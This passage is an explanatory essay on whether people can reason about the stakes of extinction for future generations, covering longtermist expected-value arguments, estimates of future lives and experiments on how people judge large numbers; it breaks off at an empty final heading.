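# Can Humans Reason About the Stakes of Extinction for All Future Generations?

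## The claim about survival, and what it takes to reason about it

Existential risks are risks that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Some philosophers hold that reducing them matters more than almost anything else people can do, because humanity's descendants might live for billions of years around many stars, and extinction would prevent all of those lives. Others reject the conclusion or one of the steps that lead to it. The argument also raises the psychological question of whether people can reason about numbers so far outside ordinary experience well enough for the conclusion to deserve trust.

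Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, described the difficulty in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter in the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Most of the chapter covers well-known errors of judgement, such as overconfidence and judging an event's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind. In the last paragraph, Yudkowsky writes that the brain "cannot multiply by 6 billion", roughly the number of people then alive, and that the stakes extend beyond those people to all the stars in all the galaxies their descendants may some day reach. He says he cannot feel our future and can only try to defend it.

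His conviction that the future is worth defending must therefore rest on an argument rather than on feeling. A version of that argument had been in print for several years.

### Existential risk, powers of ten and expected value

The usual definition of existential risk goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which counts a risk as existential if the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" what that life could become. The damage must be permanent. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade, as horrible but endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

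Existential catastrophe needs a broader definition than extinction, its most obvious example. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will inevitably die out because the universe will eventually be unable to support life, so only premature extinction should count as a catastrophe. It also would not be a loss in itself if *Homo sapiens* evolved into a different species with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being. And some disasters would leave people alive but destroy most of the future they could have had. Greaves mentions a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in very poor conditions. Extinction is still the easiest case to calculate, because the number of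 later lives is zero.

That arithmetic needs a compact notation. 10^6 is a 1 followed by six zeros, or a million; 10^9 is a billion, and 10^24 is a trillion trillion. A negative exponent gives a small fraction, so 10^-8 is one part in a hundred million. Multiplying two such numbers means adding their exponents, so 10^14 × 10^-8 = 10^6. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. 10^24 is therefore ten orders of magnitude above 10^14, or ten billion times as large, though the two look similar on the page.

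The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A rescue attempt with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 90% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 100 lives, so it scores higher than a rescue that is certain to save 50.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in hand, the astronomical stakes argument is short:

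1. The future could hold vastly many lives.
2. Those lives count morally, although nobody who would live them exists yet.
3. People alive today can change the odds that humanity survives.
4. The better of two options is the one with the higher expected value.

If all four are true, a very small improvement in the odds of survival is worth more than almost any benefit confined to the present.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the fullest statement of the reasoning in *The case for strong longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of many of our choices. For their main calculation, they equate value with total well-being and rank options by expected value. They put the expected number of future lives at 10^24 or more, and repeat the calculation with a deliberately cautious 10^14, which corresponds to humanity never leaving Earth. A project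 that lowers the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) is then worth a million lives in expectation on the cautious figure, and 10^16, or ten quadrillion, on the main one.

Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for what money can do in the near future is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000 on average. Saving a million people at that price would cost $4 billion. Even on the cautious figure, then, the imagined project does better than bednets if it costs less than $4 billion, and on the main figure it does better at almost any price. But the comparison is only as reliable as the 10^-8 figure, and the multiplication doesn't show that a real project achieves it.

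A natural doubt about trying to influence the far future is that the effects of what people do now will fade. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this is true of some decisions. Their answer for extinction relies on what they call persistent states, which are conditions the world tends to stay in for a very long time once it enters them. Humanity's non-existence is one, because the species would almost certainly not evolve again. Its existence is plausibly another, if it survives the dangers of the next few centuries. An action that shifts probability from the worse state to the better one has an effect that lasts as long as the states do.

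Shorter versions of the case tend to leave out the rule for ranking options. *Longtermism*, an essay from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists three premises: we should care how the lives of future individuals go, there could be vastly many of them, and we have an opportunity to affect how the long-run future turns out. A reader could accept all three and still prefer a certain, modest good to a tiny chance of an enormous one. Getting from the size of the future to a priority for today requires something like the expected value rule, which philosophers dispute when probabilities are tiny.

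In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley support the moral premise with the claim that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. That is hard to deny, since a burn hurts as much in the year 3000 as it does today. But if humans went extinct before then, there would be no people in the year 3000 to be hurt, and whether their absence is a loss is a separate question. Greaves notes in her paper on definitions that some approaches to population ethics give no clear verdict that it is, while some writers think early extinction would even be an improvement, given what humans do to other animals.

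One can therefore accept much of the argument and contest the rest. Alexandrie and Eden, whose book chapter is summarized in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, grant for the sake of discussion that good lives add value whenever people live them, and that most expected lives lie in the far future. They contest the special status of extinction risk, since bednets and changes in fertility norms also affect how many people live. The dispute has some practical importance, because the same reasoning has shaped published cost-effectiveness estimates for asteroids, climate change and pandemics. It continues in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), which includes supporters and critics from philosophy, economics, psychology, law and several other fields.

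### Safety before speed

Bostrom applied the argument in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. Suppose that advanced technology will one day let humanity settle other star systems and support enormous populations there. Every year of delay then means losing all the lives that people could have lived in that year. Bostrom concluded that reducing extinction risk still matters more than hurrying, because if the future lasts billions of years, lowering that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

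In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord draws the future as a curve, with time along the bottom and the value of each moment as the height. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. A delay removes a strip of that area, whereas extinction removes all of it from the date of extinction onward.

The figure of 10 million years can be derived from a future that lasts a billion years if humanity survives, with every year equally valuable. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds a hundredth of that future's value in expectation, or 10 million years' worth. A delay of 10 million years removes at most that much, and only if humanity survives. The break-even delay is therefore at least 10 million years, and it grows in proportion to the length of the future. By the same calculation, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction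 by at least a millionth of a percentage point.

The number of lives per year appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels out, so someone who has no idea whether a settled galaxy would hold 10^25 or 10^34 people per century can still follow the reasoning and check it. The reasoning requires only a ratio between two lengths of time and the assumption that future lives count.

That assumption matters a great deal, as Bostrom's later work shows. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) again asks how to trade speed against safety, now in developing AI systems that far exceed human abilities, but counts only people who already exist. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would lead to medicine that raises this to about 1,400. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still lengthens their expected lives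 as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time, some waiting often becomes worthwhile, but the best delay is typically less than ten years. If people have 40 years left on average and face a constant chance of death, about one in forty dies each year, so waiting a year lowers the chance that someone now living will benefit by roughly 2.5 percentage points. One percentage point of added safety is then worth a wait of some months. In 2003, when he counted future generations, the same percentage point was worth a wait of 10 million years. In a note at the head of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had meant to add an analysis that gives weight to possible future people but set it aside for length, and that the best timeline all things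 considered depends on factors he left out.

### Four abilities

Yudkowsky says that the brain cannot multiply by 6 billion, yet the calculations above involve multiplying by far larger numbers. Both can be true because "reasoning about the stakes" may mean at least four different abilities: calculating with the number, picturing it, feeling in proportion to it, and making good decisions based on it.

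Calculation is the easiest of them. Anyone who can add 14 and −8 can do it with exponents, and can use paper or a computer for the rest.

People fail to picture the stakes of extinction even for those now alive. Yudkowsky observes that people judge descriptions of events and lose sight of what the descriptions cover. The extinction of humanity includes the deaths of one's family, friends and everybody in one's country. He writes that people who would take great offence at a proposal to wipe Britain from the map will discuss extinction "with perfect calm". He calls this observation anecdotal and adds that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk existed when he was writing.

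Yudkowsky's remark about multiplication concerns feeling. He takes it from Albert Szent-Györgyi, the physiologist who discovered vitamin C, who said that he would risk his life for one suffering man and yet could discuss the destruction of whole cities impersonally: "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a 100 million." Szent-Györgyi could not care a hundred million times as much, and Yudkowsky doubts that a brain can produce even a thousand times the grief of one funeral. Experiments on scope neglect, the tendency to value a benefit or harm with little regard to how many it affects, suggest a similar limit.

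Choosing well is a matter of what a person does, and people can succeed or fail at it independently of the other three. A pilot in cloud can't reliably sense which way is up but can land safely by using the instruments. Similarly, someone who feels nothing at the thought of 10^24 lives may give money to the right project by following the arithmetic or the advice of someone they have reason to trust. They may also choose the right project without considering the far future, since a pandemic that would kill everyone now alive is worth preventing for the sake of those people alone.

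But correct calculation does not guarantee a good choice. Yudkowsky recalls the Castle Bravo nuclear test, in which physicists expected four to eight megatons and got fifteen. Their calculation was correct but left out a reaction in lithium-7, and at least one person died of the fallout. He also warns against hoping that people will think better because so much is at stake. In experiments on judgement, offering subjects money usually fails to remove their errors, because the errors are not deliberate and the subjects do not know how to do better.

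Anyone working through the whole argument has to complete several tasks, in roughly this order. They must estimate how many lives could follow ours, get some sense of how large that number is, and check whether their feelings respond to it. They must then judge whether the loss of those lives counts, and how much. Finally, they must estimate how far a particular action changes the odds of survival, multiply that small probability by the vast value, and choose. Errors carry forward, so an estimate of future lives that is ten orders of magnitude too high makes the product too high by the same factor, however careful the multiplication. Some of the tasks can be avoided. Bostrom compared safety with speed without needing to estimate the number of future lives, and nobody has to feel 10^24 lives in order to multiply by them. But the judgement about whether future lives count can't be avoided,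 and in Bostrom's two papers it makes the difference between waiting months and waiting millions of years.

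## Estimating how many lives could follow

About 100 billion people have lived so far. One can estimate how many will follow by considering different scenarios for how far humanity spreads, multiplying each scenario's duration by the number of lives per century, weighting the result by the probability one assigns to the scenario, and adding up the weighted results. The inputs are so uncertain that totals for single scenarios range from about 10^14 lives to more than 10^50.

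*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) works through four scenarios. Newberry wrote it for the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and calls it a working draft that "likely contains errors". Some of its arithmetic needs correcting.

### From one planet to billions of galaxies

In the smallest scenario, humanity never leaves Earth. Newberry estimates how long humanity would last partly from the age of our species. The yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000, because humans would be unlikely to have lasted this long if it were much higher. Mammal species typically survive for one to ten million years. He settles on one million years, or 10^4 centuries, and assumes that the population stays at the 11 billion that the United Nations projects for 2100. At roughly 10^10 lives per century, that gives 10^14 lives.

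That duration does not account for the dangers humans create for themselves. Newberry collects estimates of extinction risk over the next century, mostly between 1% and 20%, and argues that these risks should not reduce the total much. At worst, they would cut a million years to nothing, while a species that learned to protect itself could last hundreds of millions of years. This argument assumes that the danger eventually passes. If the risk stayed that high in every century, the expected future would be far smaller.

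Energy limits how many people a settled Solar System could support. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, so Newberry multiplies an Earth population of 11 billion by two billion and gets about 2 × 10^19 lives per century. He treats every duration between one million and five billion years as equally likely, for an average of 2.5 billion years. This gives a total of about 10^27 lives.

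His Milky Way scenario lasts 2.5 trillion years on average. Stars will keep forming for about ten trillion years. He halves that to get an average, then halves it again to allow for vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything in it. With 10^25 lives per century, the total is about 10^35.

But his figure of 10^25 lives per century is too low by a factor of at least 100,000 under the method he describes, which is to multiply the Solar System's capacity by the number of stars in the galaxy. He puts the number of stars at 10^11, so the result should be about 10^30 lives per century, and the total about 5 × 10^40. Greaves and MacAskill repeat the 10^25 in their table of scenarios. The mistake does not weaken their argument, because a larger future would strengthen it.

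In the last scenario, Newberry assumes that humanity spreads to about four billion other galaxies, each with as many people as in his Milky Way scenario. He estimates roughly 10^45 lives in total. The table gives his published totals and his estimates for futures inhabited by digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers.

| Scenario | Average duration | Biological lives | Digital lives |
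|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 1 million years | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 2.5 billion years | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 2.5 trillion years | 10^35 | 10^45 |
| Other galaxies | 2.5 trillion years | 10^45 | 10^54 |

### How much of space is within reach

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) uses standard cosmology to calculate a physical limit on the number of galaxies in the last scenario. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves the Earth today will never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the region inside that distance the affectable universe. It contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars in about 20 billion galaxies, which are less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can in principle observe.

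Spacecraft would not travel as far as light does. A civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach a tenth as far in every direction, and so cover a thousandth of the volume. If it could not exceed about 0.2% of the speed of light, it might never leave the Milky Way.

The date of departure matters much less than the speed of travel. The affectable universe loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or three galaxies. Waiting a million years would put 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20%, which fits Bostrom's ranking of safety above an early start. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain within reach.

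These limits depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord notes that if it did not, there might be no limit to the number of galaxies a civilisation could reach. That would be a problem for the estimate, because any nonzero credence in an infinite number of lives makes the expected number infinite. The physicists Krauss and Starkman (2000) conclude in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that eternal life in material form is implausible in any universe, though they leave open some exotic ways around the limit.

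Other civilisations might also settle parts of space before we reach them. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, models two civilisations that both expand as fast as they can, and finds that almost any plausible sighting of another such civilisation would mean some limit on how far ours could spread. Newberry's totals for the larger scenarios do not account for other civilisations.

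### Digital minds as a multiplier

Whether digital minds are included affects the totals more than almost any other assumption. Bostrom's 2003 paper gives a simple estimate without them. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10^13 stars. If each star supports 10^10 biological people, the supercluster holds 10^23 people at a time. Dividing that by the roughly three billion seconds in a century gives his estimate that more than 10^13 potential lives are lost for every second settlement is delayed.

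For the digital version, he replaces people per star with computing power per star. He assumes that advanced technology could get 10^42 operations per second out of one star's resources, and that running a human mind takes at most about 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 minds, and the supercluster 10^38, which is 10^15 times his earlier estimate for the same stars.

Newberry instead calculates from power, assuming that 1% of the available sunlight goes to digital minds and that each needs about as much power as a human brain, between 12 and 20 watts. This gives about 10^4 times as many digital as biological inhabitants for both the Earth and the Solar System. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has figures of 10^35 biological and 10^58 digital lives, a ratio of 10^23, although Newberry warns against applying that ratio at every scale. The two ratios differ by 19 orders of magnitude.

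The estimates could differ by even more, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. Ord describes a civilisation that waits more than a trillion years and then computes extremely slowly, which could in theory let it do vastly more computation with the same energy. He treats this as an upper bound, since hardware that works at such low temperatures may be impossible.

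The multiplier could also be zero, because a galaxy full of computers would contain no lives if computers cannot be conscious. Newberry relies partly on surveys in which most machine learning experts expected AI to match human abilities eventually, but he accepts that such a system need not be a person. Greaves and MacAskill add that, on the leading philosophical theories of mind, consciousness does not require biology. That is a reason to take the possibility of conscious computers seriously, but it does not show how likely they are.

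Newberry treats digital minds and space settlement as independent, but Ord thinks that journeys between galaxies, which last for millions of years, would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood humans. Suppose someone gives a 1% credence each to digital minds and to settling other galaxies. If the two are independent, the credence in both together is 0.01%. If only digital minds can make the journey, the credence in both is 1%, and the largest scenario adds a hundred times as much to the expected number of lives. Newberry acknowledges that digital minds would make settlement easier, so he regards his assumption as conservative.

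### How many could live and how many to expect

Each total in the table assumes that its scenario comes true. A common error is to treat the number of people who *could* live as the number we should *expect* to live. The Effective Altruism Forum post *strong longtermism is simply correct* begins by claiming that the future could contain 10^58 people and soon concludes that nearly all the expected impact of our actions falls on future people. The conclusion may be right, but it requires a credence for each possible future, which the 10^58 figure does not provide.

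The same confusion can arise about civilisation's lifespan. Tarsney points out in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the same figure may be a conservative estimate of how long civilisation could survive and a very optimistic estimate of how long it will. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, but David Thorstad has argued that this does not show that the expected number of future people is very large. Wilkinson cites this argument in *How to neglect the long term*, but finds a reply by Richard Chappell persuasive.

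Critics sometimes make the reverse error. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* presents 10^45 digital people living happily in computer simulations across the Milky Way as the vision of longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill include that scenario in their table, but their case does not require anyone to expect or want it, and their cautious figure of 10^14 lives leaves it out.

People also easily overlook how much the largest scenario contributes to the expected number of future lives. Suppose someone expects 10 billion people per century for a million years, or 10^14 lives. If they now give a 50% credence to there being no future lives at all, the expected number only halves. If instead they give a 1% credence to a trillion people per century for 100 million years, it rises a hundredfold. Greaves and MacAskill, who give this example, note that even a 0.01% credence in a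 fully settled Milky Way adds 10^32 lives. With that scenario included, dividing the remaining credence differently among the smaller ones hardly changes the expected number.

Greaves and MacAskill therefore say in their 2021 working paper that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10^24. Using the scenarios in their table, an estimate reaches that figure with a credence of one in a thousand that humanity will settle the Solar System, or one in a trillion that it will settle the Milky Way. They think much lower credences would be overconfident, because there is no known scientific obstacle to space settlement. They ask how surprised one would be to learn that our descendants had spread across many solar systems, compared with how surprised one would be to win the lottery.

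The comparison counts against being certain that settlement will never happen, but it is less help in choosing between a probability of one in a thousand and one in a billion. Few people have practice in telling such probabilities apart, and there is no record of past settlements to check them against. Yet choosing the lower one reduces the expected number of lives from 10^24 to 10^18, which is Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate. The figure of 10^24 therefore depends partly on how much credence Greaves and MacAskill think a sensible person must give to events nobody has seen.

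### A sceptic's sum

Newberry tests his conclusion on "an extremely conservative reader", who gives no credence to humanity settling the Milky Way or any other galaxy, and only a 1 in 10,000 credence to it settling the Solar System. This reader also expects only a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital minds, which use resources a billion times as efficiently as biological people. Even so, Newberry reports an expected 10^28 future lives.

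The inputs he lists give a much smaller number:

- Earth contributes 10^14 lives, at a credence of about 1.
- The Solar System contributes 10^-4 × 10^27 = 10^23 lives.
- Digital minds add a fraction of 10^-12 × 10^9 = 10^-3, or about 10^20 lives.

The total is about 10^23, which is 100,000 times smaller than the published figure of 10^28. A misprinted exponent can't fully explain the difference, because Newberry also writes the number in words, as 10 billion billion billion. The published figure is also ten times the number of biological lives this reader would expect if Solar System settlement were certain.

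His computer model may explain this. It is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each input from a range of possibilities and averages the results. A few enormous draws can pull the average far above what typical values would give. For instance, if the range for the efficiency of digital minds had an average of 10^17 instead of 10^9, their contribution alone would be 10^28. Such a range is possible, since Bostrom's 2014 figures imply an even larger ratio. But then the sceptic's total would come almost entirely from digital minds, which the sceptic was supposed to doubt, and would depend on an average that the published table does not show.

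If the expected number of lives is 10^28, even an extreme sceptic's estimate exceeds Greaves and MacAskill's minimum of 10^24. If it is 10^23, the estimate is a tenth of that minimum, so the sceptic does not count as reasonable by their standard. But 10^23 is still a billion times the Earth-only figure, so Newberry's broader claim that a small credence in space settlement produces a vast expected future still holds.

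Newberry thanks five colleagues for comments on an earlier version, but the discrepancy remained in the version he released. An online bibliography's summary of Newberry repeats the 10^28. In a charity's accounts, an error of the same size would turn a budget of $1 million into $100 billion, and any reader would notice. But 10^23 and 10^28 both just look huge, so only someone who redoes the multiplication will find the discrepancy.

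### The doomsday argument

Another objection is the doomsday argument, due to the physicist Brandon Carter. If it succeeded, it would shrink these estimates without any new facts about extinction or space travel. It treats each of us as a random draw from a list of all the people who will ever live, in order of birth. If 10^14 people are still to come, everyone alive today is in roughly the first thousandth of the list, which would be surprising for a random draw. On this argument, our early position is therefore evidence that the list is shorter.

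Suppose the total number of people who will ever live is either 200 billion or 100 trillion, and the two seem equally likely at first. The chance of randomly drawing the 100-billionth person is one in 200 billion if the total is small, and one in 100 trillion if it is large. Someone who learns that they are roughly the 100-billionth person should therefore think the small total 500 times as likely as the large one.

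Newberry gives three replies. The first uses the Self-Indication Assumption, according to which we should reason as if we were random draws from all *possible* observers. A world with 500 times as many people offers 500 times as many chances of existing, so our existence favours the large total by a factor of 500. This exactly cancels the effect of our place in the list. A problem with the assumption is that it makes our existence strong evidence for whichever theory implies the most people.

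He also argues that the doomsday argument implies an infinite expected total. If our place in the list is random, there is a one in ten chance that the final total is more than ten times the number born so far, a one in a hundred chance that it is more than a hundred times, and so on. Each tenfold range of totals is ten times less likely than the one before but ten times larger, so each adds the same amount to the expected total, about 230 billion people, and the sum is infinite because the ranges never end.

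In a universe like the one Ord describes, however, the series ends. The 34 tenfold increases between the 10^11 people born so far and Newberry's largest biological scenario of 10^45 together add about 8 trillion people, less than a tenth of his estimate for a humanity that never leaves Earth. So this reply works only if the population could grow without limit, and Newberry's own scenarios assume that it can't.

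Newberry's last reply is that the argument at most provides a starting point, which we should revise in light of the evidence about humanity's prospects. This is a fair answer to anyone who predicts the future from birth order alone. It works less well against the example with two possibilities, because a person can include all the other evidence in the initial odds, and their place in the list still shifts those odds by a factor of 500. The defence therefore depends mainly on the Self-Indication Assumption, or on denying that people should think of themselves as random draws. Newberry is right that philosophers have not settled the matter.

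### What counts as a life

All these totals count lives, so they depend on how long a life lasts. Newberry's figure of 11 billion lives per century assumes about a hundred years. If people lived for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's 2026 example, the same population would produce only a fourteenth as many lives, though just as many years of life. The notes to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* count life-years instead. A population a tenth of today's size that lasted a million years would add 7.75 × 10^14 life-years to the 3.7 × 10^12 that people have lived so far. The past total is about 0.5% of the future one, but the ratio is printed the wrong way round in the note.

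Life-years work well as a unit for humans but less well for digital minds. A mind that ran extremely slowly to save energy, as in Ord's cold and distant future, might take millions of calendar years to have one human day's worth of experiences.

It is also doubtful that the future lives being counted will all be human. Newberry expects that, over long enough periods, evolution or technology will change our descendants until human lives are no longer a relevant unit. He therefore counts "human-life-equivalents" and assumes that this unit keeps its moral meaning throughout the scenarios. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, including other species and digital beings. Wilkinson lets the reader decide whether "people" means only humans or a much wider class of beings who matter morally.

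Ord raises the related problem that, over billions of years, a civilisation's values might drift so far that we would be tempted to say others had replaced it. Even if its successors were numerous and intelligent, their lives might be much better or much worse than ours. If each of their lives contained a hundredth of the well-being of a human life, 10^27 of them would be worth 10^25 human lives. If their lives were worse than no life at all, more of them would make the future worse.

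## Grasping a number too large to picture

Nobody can picture 10^24 of anything, so a reader who accepts that estimate of future lives may wonder whether they have understood it. That depends on whether understanding a number requires picturing it. Philosophers argued that it does not, long before psychologists began testing how people handle millions and billions.

### Understanding without an image

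In the sixth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641, Cambridge edition 1996), René Descartes compares a triangle with a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides. He understands both equally well, but he can picture only the triangle's sides. When he tries to picture a chiliagon, a blurred figure may come to mind, but he points out that it isn't a chiliagon, because it is no different from what he pictures when he thinks of a myriagon, which has ten thousand sides. The blurred figure also doesn't help him discover what distinguishes a chiliagon from other polygons.

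A person whose mental images of a chiliagon and a myriagon are identical can still use geometry to tell them apart. The angles of a polygon with *n* sides add up to (*n* − 2) × 180 degrees, which is 179,640 degrees for a chiliagon and 1,799,640 for a myriagon. Similarly, people can't picture the difference between 10^24 lives and 10^27 lives, but they can subtract the exponents to find that the second number is a thousand times the first.

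The chiliagon example supports the claim that people can reason about 10^24 lives, but it has two limits. First, a chiliagon's definition is enough to work out its properties, while "10^24 lives" gives only a quantity. Someone judging how bad it would be to lose those lives also needs to know what they would be like. Second, the example shows only that people *can* reason from a definition. Someone who relies on a blurred mental image instead will reach the same opinion about 10^24 lives and 10^27.

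In *The Critique of Judgement*, Immanuel Kant explains where our ability to picture a large magnitude fails. He divides taking in a magnitude by eye into two operations. Apprehension goes through the parts one after another and can continue forever. Comprehension holds the parts together in a single view, and it soon reaches a maximum because the first parts fade from the imagination as later ones arrive. Kant uses this to explain a traveller's advice about how far to stand from the pyramids. From too close, the eye takes so long to move from the base to the summit that the lower tiers have partly faded before the viewer takes in the last ones. From too far away, the tiers are too indistinct to have any effect.

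Counting has no such maximum. Kant notes that arithmetic gets equally far whether we count in tens or in fours, and whether the unit is a foot or the diameter of the Earth. He assigns finite numbers to the understanding rather than to reason. The understanding can build up any finite number by adding units, whereas reason requires us to think of even an infinite series as a completed whole. Oroño (2022), in *Two Conceptions of Infinity in Kant's Mathematical Sublime*, distinguishes the idea of always being able to add another unit from the idea of an infinite whole given all at once. A finite number like 10^24 requires neither idea, so on Kant's account it is no harder to think about than any other number.

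He adds, however, that numbers only express size relative to a unit, so any chain of measurements must end in a unit that people grasp directly. Saying that a mountain is a hundred trees high helps only someone who knows how tall a tree is. For future lives, the unit is one life, which every reader knows from experience. This helps less with digital minds, which make up most of the lives in some of the largest estimates, because nobody knows what it would be like to be one, or whether it would be like anything.

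Research on languages with few number words suggests that people depend on symbols for much smaller numbers too. Pitt and colleagues (2022) describe experiments in which adults from two Amazonian peoples, the Pirahã and the Mundurukú, tried to reproduce a set of objects exactly. The adults did well only up to about four objects and approximated beyond that. Deaf Nicaraguans whose home-made sign languages lack a counting routine showed a similar pattern. If people already need words or a counting procedure to think exactly about seven pebbles, then relying on symbols to think about 10^24 is an extreme case of something they do every day.

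### A million halfway to a billion

People who know the words for large numbers and can count with them still misjudge how far apart the numbers are. Landy, Silbert and Goldin tested this in 2013 by asking American adults to place large numbers on a line. On a metre-long line from a thousand to a billion, a million would belong about one millimetre from the left end.

About half the participants placed the numbers roughly where they belonged. Most of the others put a million about halfway along the line. This group made up about 35% of everyone tested, according to the science magazine Nautilus in *How to Understand Extreme Numbers*. They spaced the numbers correctly within each half of the line, but seem to have treated "thousand, million, billion" as evenly spaced steps, like "one, two, three". This puts 500 million three quarters of the way along instead of in the middle.

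The error therefore depends on the labels. Many people who could compare 2 million with 800 million treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly identical, although the second is about twice the first. These people tended to be more optimistic about largely ineffective policies in imaginary geopolitical scenarios. This is what we would expect if they thought a million was halfway to a billion, because a programme that reached a million out of a billion people in need would then seem to have reached half of them.

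The 2013 results suggested that only a minority of people used number words as categories. Landy, Charlesworth and Ottmar (2016), in *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation*, found that most or all participants showed jumps in position and response time near category boundaries. Accurate participants exaggerated the contrasts between numbers within a category, while inaccurate ones shifted their answers towards the category's centre. So even people who place large numbers well do not seem to treat the line as one continuous scale.

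People can make the same mistake with exponents. The number 10^19 looks halfway between 10^14 and 10^24 because 19 is halfway between 14 and 24, but on a metre-long number line from 10^14 to 10^24, it would be a hundredth of a millimetre from the left end.

Practice may be able to correct people's distorted sense of large numbers. In *Knowledge on the line*, Chesney and Matthews (2013) took ranges of numbers that adults can normally space evenly on a line and presented them in unfamiliar formats. The adults' answers then looked logarithmic, meaning that they gave equal space to equal ratios. Since the quantities were of a familiar size, the distortion must have come from the notation. The result also suggests that people will have trouble with 10^24, because few ever use exponents outside a science class.

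### What rescaling achieves

If large numbers are hard to tell apart, turning them into small ones should help. Saiewitz and Piercey (2019), in *Too Big to Comprehend?*, found that people's support for a government spending proposal did not depend on whether it would cost $718 million or $718 billion. Support did depend on cost once the researchers restated the totals in more practical terms. In a country of 300 million people, the two totals come to about $2.40 and $2,400 per person.

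Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022), in *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, tested the same idea in four experiments, with about 400 online participants in each. In the first, people rated from 0 to 100 how well a COVID-19 relief package would address the economic damage. Some read about a national package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion, and others about a payment to each taxpayer of either $1,200 or $24,000. The larger amount was 20 times the smaller in both cases, but it raised the average rating by about 36 points for the individual payments and only about 10 for the national packages.

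If people's sense of number were logarithmic, a twentyfold increase should have had the same effect in both cases. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues conclude that people must compress large numbers even more than a logarithmic scale implies. But the experiment alone can't establish this, because the individual payments were not the national totals divided by the population. A cheque for $24,000 would change many people's lives, and participants may have been responding to that.

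The next two experiments used a task with correct answers. Participants saw the costs of eight government programmes for three seconds each, then ranked the programmes by cost from memory. A perfect ranking earned a $5 bonus. Eight programmes make 28 pairs, and a person guessing at random would order 14 of them correctly on average. Participants who saw national totals ordered an average of 17.9 pairs correctly, while those who saw costs per capita averaged 19.2.

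Amounts per head are more familiar than national budgets, which could explain the improvement. To rule this out, Boyce-Jacino and colleagues repeated the experiment with a unit nobody uses, the "capitol dome". One dome was worth $20 million, the estimated cost of the materials in the dome of the US Capitol, so a $1 billion programme cost 50 domes. The average score again rose, from 18.3 pairs to 19.9, so smaller numbers seem to help even when the unit is unfamiliar.

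In the final experiment, people chose which of two programmes to fund. Some pairs differed only in price. Participants picked the cheaper programme 69% of the time when they saw costs per head, and 63% when they saw national totals.

These improvements are real but small. Rescaling makes people more sensitive to the differences between large numbers, but people in the rescaled conditions still ordered about 30% of the pairs wrongly. Some of those errors are probably due to memory.

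### Building up a scale in steps

Resnick, Newcombe and Shipley (2016), in *Dealing with Big Numbers*, tried teaching instead. Their 80 students learned about the history of the Earth and distances in the Solar System. For each subject, half the students spent 45 minutes working through ten one-metre lines, each representing a larger scale than the last. The first timeline covered 20 years of the student's own life, and the last covered the Earth's 4.6 billion years. On every new line, the student calculated where all the previous ones would begin. The other half spent the same amount of time putting the same periods or distances in order as a puzzle.

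Kant describes the same method. He suggests using a man's height to judge a tree, the tree to judge a mountain, the mountain to judge the diameter of the Earth, and so on to the planetary system and the Milky Way.

Students who had learned both subjects with the nested lines placed events, planets and numbers more accurately afterwards than those who had only done puzzles. One set of nested lines was enough to improve their placement of distances, but improving their placement of times took both sets. A common mistake was to put the first dinosaurs near the middle of Earth's history, when they belong about 5% of the way back from the present.

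The training made no measurable difference to students' scores on multiple-choice questions about the same material, a few of which required comparing the lengths of time between events. Resnick and colleagues also tested everyone in the same session as the training, so their results don't show how long the improvement lasted. Being able to place a number correctly doesn't guarantee that a person will reason well with it.

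### The experiments end far below 10^24

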